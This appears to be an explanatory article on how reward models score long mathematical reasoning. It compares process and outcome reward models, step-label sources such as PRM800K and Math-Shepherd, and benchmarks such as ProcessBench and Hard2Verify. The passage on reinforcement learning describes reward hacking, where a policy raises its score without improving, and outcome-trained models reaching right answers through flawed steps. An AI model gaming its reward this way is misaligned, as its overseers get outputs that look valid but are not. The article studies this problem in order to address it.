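# Why reward models score long mathematical reasoning poorly, and what that does to training

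## How reward models score a chain of reasoning

A reward model is a machine-learned model that takes in a question and a language model's answer and returns a number meant to track how good the answer is. Developers use that number to choose among several answers and to train the language model further. In mathematics, "good" means that the final answer is right and the argument leading to it is valid. A solution can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

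In reinforcement learning, the language model whose outputs are scored is called the policy. The steps it writes, either before its answer or as the answer itself, are its chain of thought. A homework problem takes a few lines, while an olympiad proof can take dozens of steps, each depending on the ones before. Long mathematical reasoning is hard to score because a single bad step can invalidate the whole argument.

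Aligning a model's mathematical reasoning means training it to produce valid arguments, not ones that merely look valid or happen to end in the right number. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) relate this to alignment in general. They argue that feedback on each step directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse, while feedback on the final result relies on the outcome as a proxy, which a model may learn to exploit.

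The approach goes back to work at OpenAI on grade-school word problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each one by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. Using that model to pick the best of 100 new solutions helped about as much as making the policy 30 times larger. They also identified a weakness in the labels, which count solutions as correct even when they reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

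### One flawed solution and three kinds of scorer

Take the problem of finding every real number n with n² + 9 = 6n, and suppose a policy writes this:

1. Move everything to the left: n² − 6n + 9 = 0.
2. Factor the left side: (n − 3)(n + 3) = 0.
3. So n = 3 or n = −3.
4. Check both in the original equation. For n = 3 it reads 18 = 18, which holds. For n = −3 it reads 18 = −18, which fails. The answer is n = 3.

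The answer is right, but step 2 is wrong because (n − 3)(n + 3) equals n² − 9. The correct factorisation is (n − 3)². The check in step 4 rejects the spurious candidate, so the mistake doesn't affect the answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) manually checked solutions with right answers from one of the Qwen team's own mathematics models. They found flawed steps in a substantial share of them, and the share grew as the problems got harder.

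If x is the problem and y_1, …, y_T are the steps (here T = 4), an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score, r(x, y_1, …, y_T). If its training labels came from final answers, as in the work of Cobbe and colleagues, then solutions like this one were labeled correct in the training set. A model that had learned those labels perfectly would accept this solution, as it was trained to do.

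A process reward model (PRM) scores every step t from 1 to T. The score, r(x, y_1, …, y_t), depends on the problem x and the steps up to and including t. In the example, it should drop at step 2. Training a PRM requires labels for individual steps, and Lightman and colleagues paid people to supply about 800,000 of them, known as PRM800K.

How to score the steps after step 2 is a matter of convention, because step 3 does follow from step 2 and the arithmetic in step 4 is correct. One way to avoid this question is first-error detection, the task of identifying the earliest wrong step in a solution or saying that there is none. Lightman and colleagues similarly supervised each solution in their training data only up to its first mistake.

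A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its own check of a solution before giving a verdict. The prompt in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, tells the model to think the solution through first, then output a 1 or a 0 for each paragraph and another for the final answer. A paragraph that relies on an earlier wrong one also gets a 0. The correct output for the example is therefore 1, 0, 0, 0 for the steps and 1 for the answer. Step 4 gets a 0 because its claim to have found every solution relies on the incorrect factorisation.

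Turning a written check into a number takes one more move. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, end the check with a yes-or-no question about whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Since one written check may itself contain a mistake, they sample K of them, v_1 to v_K, and average:

r(x, y) = (1/K) × [p(Yes | x, y, v_1) + … + p(Yes | x, y, v_K)], with K = 32 by default.

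In one of the paper's examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and takes one streaming service at $10, plus a bundle of two others that cost $10 each before a 20% discount. The solution calculates the bundle's price as $8, but the correct price is $16. A scorer that returned a number with no written check gave this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier gave it 0.0015. In a second example, where the solution makes a mistake in rearranging the equation of a line, the two scores were 0.827 and 0.438, so the written check lowered the score but did not clearly mark the solution as wrong.

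*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) provides better evidence than two displayed examples can. It reports a controlled comparison between a judge that reasons in writing before giving its verdict and one that answers immediately, with the same training data and base models for both. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, where the judge must pick the better of two answers, the 32-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first scored 98.3% and the other scored 90.9%. Reasoning first takes more computing time, because the judge must write a passage of text for every verdict.

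### From step scores to one score

A process reward model scores each of the T steps in a solution, but choosing between solutions requires a single score for each. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) lists the usual ways to reduce the step scores to one: take the minimum, multiply them together, or keep only the last.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose the policy has written three solutions to the problem above. The first is the flawed solution, with step scores of 0.98, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.97. The second is sound and works through the quadratic formula in ten small lines, each scoring 0.90. The third is also sound but shorter. It goes straight to (n − 3)² = 0 and concludes, and its two lines score 0.80 each.

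| Solution | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, four steps | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Sound, ten steps | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Sound, two steps | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

A different solution ranks first in each column: the ten-line solution by the minimum, the two-line solution by the product, and the flawed solution by the last step. The flawed solution also ranks above the sound ten-line one by the product, because ten scores slightly below 1 lower the product more than one low score does.

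Lightman and colleagues score a solution by the product of its step scores, which they acknowledge slightly disfavours solutions with more steps. Using the minimum step score instead made little difference in their tests. When they picked the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, they got 78.2% of problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Their labellers could also mark a step neutral, and when the scoring treated neutral steps as wrong, the product got 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%.

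Averaging the step scores removes the penalty on length. *VersaPRM* (2025) includes the plain average among its rules. *Grounding the Score* (2026), on PRMs for problems that combine images and text, uses the geometric mean (the T-th root of the product) and found it best or nearly best among five rules. But either kind of average dilutes a single bad step. In the example, the geometric means are 0.90 for the ten-line solution, 0.81 for the flawed one and 0.80 for the terse one, so the flawed solution moves ahead of the terse one, which is sound.

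Whether to multiply the step scores or use only the last one depends on what a step score means. If r(x, y_1, …, y_t) is the probability that step t is correct given that all earlier steps are, then by the chain rule of probability the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If the score instead rates the entire partial solution up to step t, as *CoLD* (2025) defines it, the last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts the same doubt several times.

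Many PRMs forecast the chance that the policy, continuing from the current step, will reach the right final answer. Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team argue that developers shouldn't multiply these forecasts, since each one depends on the others. If the forecasts on a hard problem rise from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.8 and then 0.95, their product is only 0.23, mostly because the problem looked hard at the start. Consistent with this, they found that using only the last step's score clearly worked best for PRMs trained on forecast-style labels. For PRMs trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge, taking the product or the minimum of the step scores worked better. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had earlier reported a similar split.

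The last-step rule still has a drawback, which the Qwen researchers acknowledge, in that it departs from the purpose of a PRM. Only the last step's score counts, so the rule catches an early error only if that score is low too. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes how PQM, a process reward model that learns to rank steps against one another, can give high scores again after a fatal error. The 0.97 on step 4 of the flawed solution is the same kind of failure.

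### What developers do with the score

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N complete solutions to a problem, the scorer rates them all, and the user sees only the top one. A better scorer picks a correct solution more often, if the N include one. More samples make that likelier, but they also give the scorer more chances to rate a wrong solution highest. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

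Guided search applies the score earlier, while the policy is still writing the solution. In beam search, a common version, the program keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, has the policy propose several next steps for each, scores all the extended versions and discards all but the best. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, tests PRMs with a beam of four. The scorer must be able to rate unfinished solutions. Its mistakes also do more harm than in best-of-N, because rejecting a sound step discards every solution that would have followed from it, and accepting a flawed one uses the remaining computation to extend a solution that has already failed.

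In reinforcement learning, the policy writes solutions, the scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make highly rated solutions more probable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the two main forms of the objective. With an outcome-level reward R, training maximises the expected value of R(x, y), a single number given at the end. With step-level rewards, it maximises the expected value of the sum R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T, with one reward given at the end of each step.

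That sum can be misleading. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes maximising the expected number of correct steps from maximising the probability that all of them are correct. A ten-step argument with one fatal flaw has nine correct steps, while a flawless three-step proof has only three. The first goal therefore favours the flawed argument, though a mathematician would accept only the short proof.

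Reinforcement learning also compounds a scorer's errors. A false positive, meaning a flawed step or solution that the scorer accepts as correct, spoils one answer in best-of-N, but in training it teaches the policy to produce more like it. This can end in reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. Pan and colleagues add that training steadily moves the policy away from the kind of text the reward model learned from, so the scorer has to extrapolate. Many developers avoid a learned scorer and reward the policy through an automatic check, usually of the final answer, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), although a final-answer check would give full marks to the flawed solution above.

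### Measuring a scorer

Researchers evaluate a scorer by comparing its outputs with labels they trust. If the outputs are numbers, they first set a threshold and count anything above it as accepted and anything below it as rejected. Accuracy, the share of outputs that match the labels, is very misleading when most steps are correct. For example, if 900 of the 1,000 steps in a test are correct, a scorer that accepts every step is 90% accurate but misses all 100 incorrect steps.

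The remedy is to measure correct and flawed items separately. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct items that the scorer accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed items that it rejects. "Positive" here means judged correct; some papers use the word the other way round, for the detection of an error. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, combine the two rates in the two standard ways:

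Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A scorer that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of zero. A coin toss also gets a balanced accuracy of 50%, so a scorer at that level is no better than chance. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of checking programs for AI agents, rescales balanced accuracy to TPR + TNR − 100, so any scorer that always gives the same verdict gets zero. Balanced F1 also penalizes a gap between the two rates. A scorer with rates of 95% and 55% has the same balanced accuracy as one with 75% for both, but its balanced F1 is about 70% rather than 75%.

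Real scorers are often much better at accepting error-free solutions than at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team tested Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct as a judge on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution. On the hardest problems, the model accepted 96.3% of the error-free solutions but located the first error in only 19.0% of the solutions with errors. ProcessBench uses the harmonic mean of these two figures, which is 31.7%, while their plain mean is about 58%.

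### What length does to a pass mark

A scorer can have respectable-looking accuracy on single steps and still be close to useless on a long proof. For example, a scorer might accept a sound step 98% of the time and reject a flawed step 30% of the time. A solution passes only if every step passes, which is also how Pandit and colleagues grade whole solutions. The example assumes that the scorer's errors are independent, so a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next.

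If a scorer independently accepts each sound step with probability 0.98 and each flawed step with probability 0.70, and a solution passes only when every step is accepted, then a sound 30-step solution passes with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The scorer therefore rejects about 45% of sound solutions of that length. It also accepts about 39% of solutions with 29 sound steps and one flawed step (0.98²⁹ × 0.70).

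The ratio between the two pass rates is 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4, regardless of the solution's length. At five steps, 90% of sound solutions pass and 65% of those with one flaw do. At a hundred steps, the rates are 13% and 9%. So if half the solutions in a pool are sound and the rest have one flaw each, about 58% of those that pass are sound, a small gain over the original 50%.

The scorer also often rejects flawed solutions for the wrong reason. It rejects 61 of every 100 flawed 30-step solutions, but it flags the actual flaw in only 30 of those 61. It rejects the other 31 because it wrongly flags a sound step. When the flaw is at step 15, the first step the scorer flags is the right one about 23% of the time.

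Raising the threshold rejects more flawed solutions but also more sound ones. Suppose a stricter threshold doubles the share of flawed steps rejected to 60% and lowers the share of sound steps accepted to 95%. The flawed 30-step solution now passes only 9% of the time, but the sound one passes only 21% of the time. This may be acceptable in best-of-N, as long as some sound solution passes. In reinforcement learning, it withholds the reward from about four in five sound solutions.

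The weakest assumption in this calculation is that scoring errors are independent across steps. One policy writes all 30 steps in one style, and style affects scores. *CoLD* treats step length as inflating a PRM's score whether or not the step is correct, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often score plausible but incorrect steps highly. Errors with a common cause tend to occur together. In the extreme case, the scorer either accepts every sound step in a solution or rejects the whole solution. Sound 30-step proofs then pass 98% of the time, up from 55%, but flawed ones pass about 69% of the time because false alarms on their sound steps now rarely stop them.

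Repeated checking also helps less when the checks make correlated errors. Suppose a generative verifier checks each step 32 times and averages the verdicts, scoring 1 for sound and 0 for flawed. If each check independently has a 30% chance of catching a flaw, flawed steps average about 0.70 and sound ones about 0.98, which makes them easy to tell apart. If every check instead misses the same seven flaws in ten, the steps with those flaws average 1, and no number of further checks will separate them from sound steps.

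## Where step labels come from: PRM800K and Math-Shepherd

A process reward model learns from step labels, so recurring mistakes in the labels tend to recur in its scores. The two standard ways to get these labels are to pay people to check solutions line by line or to have a program infer the labels from final answers. Using a program is far cheaper, but its labels measure something slightly different from a person's judgment of each step.

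### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had published a year earlier. It measured how often the final answer was wrong and what the paper calls trace error, the share of solutions with the right answer that contain at least one wrong step.

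For the step labels, annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The instructions defined such a step as one that contained incorrect information or that the writer would have to undo to reach the correct solution. All earlier steps counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. The team dropped about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

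The two approaches had similar final-answer error rates. One version of the 70-billion-parameter model learned by reinforcement learning from final answers alone, and another learned to imitate human-written solutions. With a majority vote over 96 samples, the outcome-trained model got 23.5% of answers wrong and the imitation-trained model 22.3%. Their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%, so the outcome-trained model reached right answers through bad steps much more often.

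Using a reward model to choose among the imitation-trained model's samples lowered the trace error a lot, and the type of reward model made little difference. Trace error was 4.4% with a reward model trained on final answers and 3.5% with one trained on step labels. That difference is too small to rely on, because each figure comes from only 200 solutions and depends on how many raters must flag an error. If both must, the figures fall to 0.6% and 0.5%, and if one is enough, they rise to 8.3% and 6.5%. The researchers were surprised that the predictions of the reward model trained on final answers agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from, and they warn that this may be specific to the dataset.

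A year later, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems (MATH, a set of competition questions) and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful.

Rather than sampling at random, the team chose to label solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, whereas a scorer learns little from a solution with an obvious blunder. In a smaller simulation, the team estimated that this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. Correct steps still outnumber flawed ones in the finished dataset.

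Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first error partly to keep the comparison between process and outcome supervision fair. For a correct solution, both kinds of label show that every step is correct. For a flawed one, both show that there is a mistake, and the process label adds only its location. Labeling later steps would have given process supervision a bigger advantage. Stopping at the first error also limits the labeling work, because without an answer key a person has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

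This time the PRM clearly beat the outcome reward model. Choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, it got 78.2% right, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model and 69.6% for a majority vote. Its lead grew with the number of solutions. The PRM also led on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 72.9% to the outcome model's 63.8% and the majority vote's 61.3%. On the calculus questions, the outcome model scored well below the majority vote, 68.9% against 80.0%.

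These figures don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two scorers learned from different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and, unlike the PRM's, wasn't selected for solutions that fool a PRM. So the team ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers. They trained small scorers on the same solutions with three kinds of label: step labels from the large PRM, whole-solution labels from the large PRM, and final-answer checks.

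Step labels did best at every dataset size, and whole-solution labels from the PRM did noticeably better than final-answer checks. Final-answer checks did worse than the PRM's whole-solution labels because they mark a flawed solution correct if it reaches the right answer. Step labels did better still because they also show where the mistake is.

### Labels from continued solutions

The cost of human labelling pushed researchers toward automatic methods. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, which a program can estimate by trial. It takes a problem with a known answer a*, cuts a solution off after step t, and has a language model called the completer finish it N times. If the N attempts end in answers a_1, …, a_N, the step gets one of two labels:

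Hard label = 1 if at least one a_j equals a*, and 0 otherwise

Soft label = (number of a_j equal to a*) / N

Math-Shepherd used N = 8 and a 7-billion-parameter completer to label the steps of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. It trained its PRM on the hard labels.

The flawed solution to n² + 9 = 6n from earlier goes wrong in its second step, which factors n² − 6n + 9 as (n − 3)(n + 3). Suppose the completer continues from that step eight times. Every attempt finds n = 3 or n = −3, and five of them check both values in the original equation, discard −3 and answer 3. The step's soft label is 5/8, or 0.625, and its hard label is 1. The wrong step enters the training data as a good one because later steps corrected the error.

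On harder problems, the opposite mistake happens, and a correct step is labelled as wrong. Suppose the task is to find the largest prime factor of 50⁴ + 4, and a solution starts with the key step of rewriting the number as (50² + 2)² − 100². The difference of two squares factors into 2402 × 2602, which is 4 × 1201 × 1301, and both of the large factors are prime, so the answer is 1301. But a weak completer may not spot the factorisation, or may make a mistake when checking 1301 for divisors. If it succeeds one time in twenty, the probability that all eight attempts fail, giving the step a label of 0, is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

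Let q be the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. The soft label estimates q, and the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Both depend on how good the completer is and how hard the rest of the problem is, so they measure the chance of success rather than whether the step is correct.

More attempts don't fix this. If the completer recovers from a wrong step and reaches the right answer one time in five, that step gets a hard label of 1 about 59% of the time with four attempts, 83% with eight and 97% with sixteen. A stronger completer reaches the right answer from more of the sound steps, but it also recovers from more of the wrong ones.

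Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4, the hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time. Agreement fell as N increased, which they attribute to false positives. The automatic labels were also much further from the human ones when the completer hadn't seen the questions in training. That is a concern for hard or unusual problems, and the hand check covered only the easier of their two datasets.

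Even so, the PRM was useful. When choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, it picked a correct one for 44.5% of MATH problems, against 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. As a step-by-step reward in reinforcement learning, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH accuracy from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an outcome reward model. But the PRM was worse than a majority vote at choosing among the trained model's solutions (41.1% against 42.3%). The researchers think the PRM was no longer good enough for the stronger model.

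The Math-Shepherd PRM also did better on MATH than one trained on PRM800K. This is weak evidence that automatic labels are as good as human ones, because PRM800K is a quarter the size of Math-Shepherd's dataset, and GPT-4 wrote its solutions, which differ from those of the open models tested. Wang and colleagues give both explanations. All of these results measure only whether final answers are correct.

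### The Qwen comparison

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team first followed the Math-Shepherd recipe on about 500,000 problems. Their scorers did worse than a majority vote in best-of-8. On ProcessBench, the first-error benchmark, they scored 40.2, against 56.5 for a scorer trained on PRM800K. So the team compared the sources of labels directly, adding a third in which a language model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) judges the steps of each solution.

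| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in how those solutions were labelled. Training on the model judge's labels produced a model that was better at finding errors than training on labels from continuations did. Human labels produced the best model with the smallest dataset, even though they covered only MATH problems and ProcessBench includes harder ones.

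The scorer trained on Qwen's own continuations did worst on the hardest problems. On Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level part of ProcessBench, it located the first error in 12.1% of flawed solutions and accepted only 54.4% of error-free ones, compared with 29.8% and 86.3% for the PRM800K scorer. It rejected almost half of the sound solutions, as one would expect from a scorer trained on data in which sound steps were marked as bad whenever the completer failed to reach the right answer. On GSM8K, where completers rarely fail, the continuation-trained scorer did better, with 74.0 compared with 68.2 for the PRM800K scorer.

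Zhang and colleagues explain the results with a distinction used in reinforcement learning. A PRM is supposed to evaluate the current step, while a value model predicts eventual success. A model trained on labels from continuations is therefore a value model, even if its developers call it a PRM.

Best-of-8 results did not show this. Among the three sources other than the Math-Shepherd data, best-of-8 ranked the scorers in the reverse order to ProcessBench, and scores across the whole table differ by less than two percentage points. This is because best-of-N counts a pick as a success if its final answer is right, even when the steps are flawed. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a hard problem, and three of them reach the right answer, all through flawed steps. A perfect step-checker would give all eight a low score, so its pick would be close to random, with a three-in-eight chance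 of counting as correct. A scorer that ignored the flaws and accurately predicted which final answers were right would choose one of the three, and its pick would count as correct.

The second scorer is better for someone who only wants the answer, but it is a poor guide to valid reasoning. The Qwen team found that many PRMs resembled it. ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step. The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd data identified the error in 1.2% of them, and the scorer trained on PRM800K identified it in 28.2%.

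The team also looked at where PRMs give their lowest score, since that score most affects both the minimum and the product. For four publicly available PRMs, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning PRMs for best-of-N had made them more like outcome reward models.

Their remedy is a consensus filter. They label every solution using both continuations and the model judge, and keep it only if the two methods agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A scorer trained on those did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on the continuation labels.

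They also tested how strict the continuation label should be. The most lenient rule, which labels a step wrong only if all eight attempts fail, worked best. After filtering, hard labels clearly beat soft ones. They think this is because a correct step can get a soft label below 1, which makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart.

The 7-billion-parameter PRM they built this way and released scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 and 69.3%. On ProcessBench, both scored below o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that got 87.9 when prompted to act as a critic.

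Because of the filter, the scorer rarely learns from solutions that reach the right answer and have their flaws marked. In the solution for n² + 9 = 6n, for example, if the judge catches the bad factorisation, the two labels disagree and the filter discards the solution. If the judge misses it, both labels mark the solution as sound and it stays in the training data. The released 7-billion-parameter PRM still found the error in 56.0% of the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer but flawed reasoning, presumably by generalising from similar flaws that led to wrong answers.

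### Tying each step to the outcome

Later work has changed the training objective as well as the labels. *Linking Process to Outcome* proposes conditional reward modelling, which treats a solution as a process that can go wrong once and for all. A solution enters a "wrong state" at the first step after which it can no longer produce the right answer. The model predicts h(t), the probability that this happens at step t given that it hasn't happened already. The probability that the solution is still on track after step t is then

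S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and the probability that it first goes wrong at step t is p(t) = h(t) × S(t − 1).

For a solution of T steps with the right answer, training minimises −log S(T), which pushes every h(t) toward zero. If the answer is wrong and the first error is labelled at step z, training minimises −log(1 − S(T)) − log p(z). The first term trains the model to recognise that the solution failed, and the second trains it to locate the first error.

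Because S(t) can never rise, a late step cannot restore the score after a fatal error. If the model gives the four steps of the flawed solution h values of 0.02, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05, then S is 0.98, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.35, whereas the last-step score in the earlier example jumped back to 0.97.

In reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), and these rewards add up to log S(T). Nine good steps therefore can't outweigh one fatal flaw, because each good step adds about zero to the total, while a step with an h of 0.99 lowers it by about 4.6.

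The paper retrains all the competing scorers on the Math-Shepherd data. With 128 solutions per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, conditional reward modelling got 56.6% on MATH, against 55.8% for PQM (the step-ranking method mentioned earlier) and 54.6% for an ordinary PRM. With only eight solutions, the ordinary PRM was ahead, by 54.2% to 53.0%. The paper also reports that during reinforcement learning with existing reward models, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. In its experiments, training with the conditional reward model stayed stable and did about as well as rewarding the policy based on an automatic check of its answers.

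The method still relies on final answers to decide what counts as an error. The flawed solution reaches the right answer, so its training loss is −log 0.35, or about 1.04. The easiest way to reduce this loss is to lower h(2) from 0.60 toward zero, which teaches the model to accept the bad factorisation. We can't tell from the best-of-N gains whether this matters, for the reason the Qwen team gave.

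Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, do without step labels. They train a PRM to locate errors using only whether each solution's final answer is right. The model outputs p_t (different from the p(t) above), the probability that the first t steps contain an error. Since a solution is flawed if any part of it is, the obvious way to get one prediction for the whole solution is to take the largest p_t.

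When they tried this, the PRM quickly collapsed into an outcome reward model. The last p_t covers the entire solution, so the model could predict the outcome from that alone, and it output a trivial value for every earlier step. Their fix is a weighted sum in which higher values of p_t get more weight:

Prediction = w_1 p_1 + … + w_T p_T, where w_t = exp(p_t / α) / [exp(p_1 / α) + … + exp(p_T / α)]

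Training then compares this prediction with the final-answer label. Take a four-step solution with a wrong answer and an error at step 2. A useful PRM might output 0.05, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and a collapsed one 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The maximum is 0.90 for both, but with α = 1 the weighted sum is 0.75 for the useful PRM and 0.42 for the collapsed one. The collapsed PRM's sum is further from the wrong-answer label, so training pushes its earlier values up. The value for the correct first step stays low because similar steps appear in solutions with right answers, where training pushes their values down.

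Choosing α involves a trade-off between theory and practice, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that if α is small enough, only the true labels minimise the expected loss, provided that sound steps don't turn up almost exclusively in failed solutions. But a small α brings the sum close to the maximum again. At α = 0.2, the useful PRM in the example gets 0.85 and the collapsed one 0.87, so the useful PRM loses its advantage.

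They trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions with the step labels removed, and report better results than the leading outcome-supervised PRMs at both locating errors and best-of-N selection. Those PRMs learn from final answers too, so the comparison doesn't show that outcome labels can replace human ones. The proof also assumes that each solution's label correctly records whether the solution contains an error. Labels based on the final answer violate this assumption when a flawed argument ends in the right number.

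Other researchers are looking for step labels that don't depend on the final answer. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic verification to construct flawed solutions, controlling the type and location of each error. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. It scores each step by how confident that routing is while the model writes the step, though confidence can presumably be high for a wrong step too. A proof assistant such as Lean can check steps mechanically, but only for proofs written in a formal language.

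## Checking frontier proofs step by step: Hard2Verify

Researchers trained and tested most of the scorers described so far on fairly short solutions to problems with known answers. Language models now write olympiad proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. Hard2Verify tests whether scorers can find the mistakes in such proofs. Two earlier benchmarks set similar tasks on easier material.

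### ProcessBench and PRMBench

*ProcessBench*, which the Qwen team used to compare sources of step labels, tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solve problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions, and kept 3,400 of the solutions. The models made the errors while trying to solve the problems. One problem asks for the whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ). The two have opposite signs, so a scorer should mark this step as the first error.

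Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics labelled the solutions and had a reference solution to consult. The team kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed on the label. This rule removed about 30% of solutions, so the test probably leaves out some of the errors that are hardest to judge.

Zheng and colleagues started with equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with right answers, 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems contained a flawed step, compared with 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. They see this as a limitation of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer.

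*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) asks for a verdict on every step. To create its flawed solutions, GPT-4o rewrote fully correct ones from PRM800K to include a particular kind of fault, such as a contradiction between two steps, a missing condition or a circular argument. The benchmark has 6,216 cases in nine categories, including a small one with only correct solutions to test for false alarms.

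Injecting errors lets researchers see which kinds of error a scorer misses. But the errors that GPT-4o writes on request for PRMBench may not resemble those a model makes by accident, and volunteers checked only a tenth of the cases. PRMBench also counts redundant steps as errors, although they don't make a solution invalid.

On PRMBench's main metric, which combines performance on correct and flawed steps, people scored 83.8 and the best models scored 68.8. Some process reward models (PRMs) accepted most steps, including flawed ones. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of flawed ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, accepting 82.9% of correct steps and rejecting 58.2% of flawed ones. Across seven PRMs, Song and colleagues found almost no relation between the PRMBench score and success in best-of-8 selection, which fits the Qwen team's finding that best-of-N hides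 flawed steps.

### Two hundred olympiad solutions

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to collect natural errors by strong models on hard problems. They took 80 problems, all released by the organisers in 2024 or 2025, from ten contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem. The team removed unsuitable solutions, such as those with a few very dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, so a verifier can't rely on remembering the answer.

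Fifty-two annotators labelled the steps, and 35 of them had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, each solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review. A step counted as correct only if it was true and sufficiently justified. Annotators had to confirm that the conditions of any cited theorem held, and that a second case worked like the first if the step relied on that.

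A step that relies on an earlier error also counts as wrong, even if its own logic is fine. This is stricter than olympiad marking, which awards partial credit on a scale from 0 to 7.

The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. A solution counts as correct only if all its steps do, and the published percentages imply that 42 solutions passed and 158 failed. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. The flawed solutions average about five wrong steps each, and many of those steps may be wrong only because they rely on an earlier mistake. The step scores therefore depend heavily on whether a verifier catches the original error and recognizes which later steps it makes wrong.

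### Weak verifiers accept almost everything

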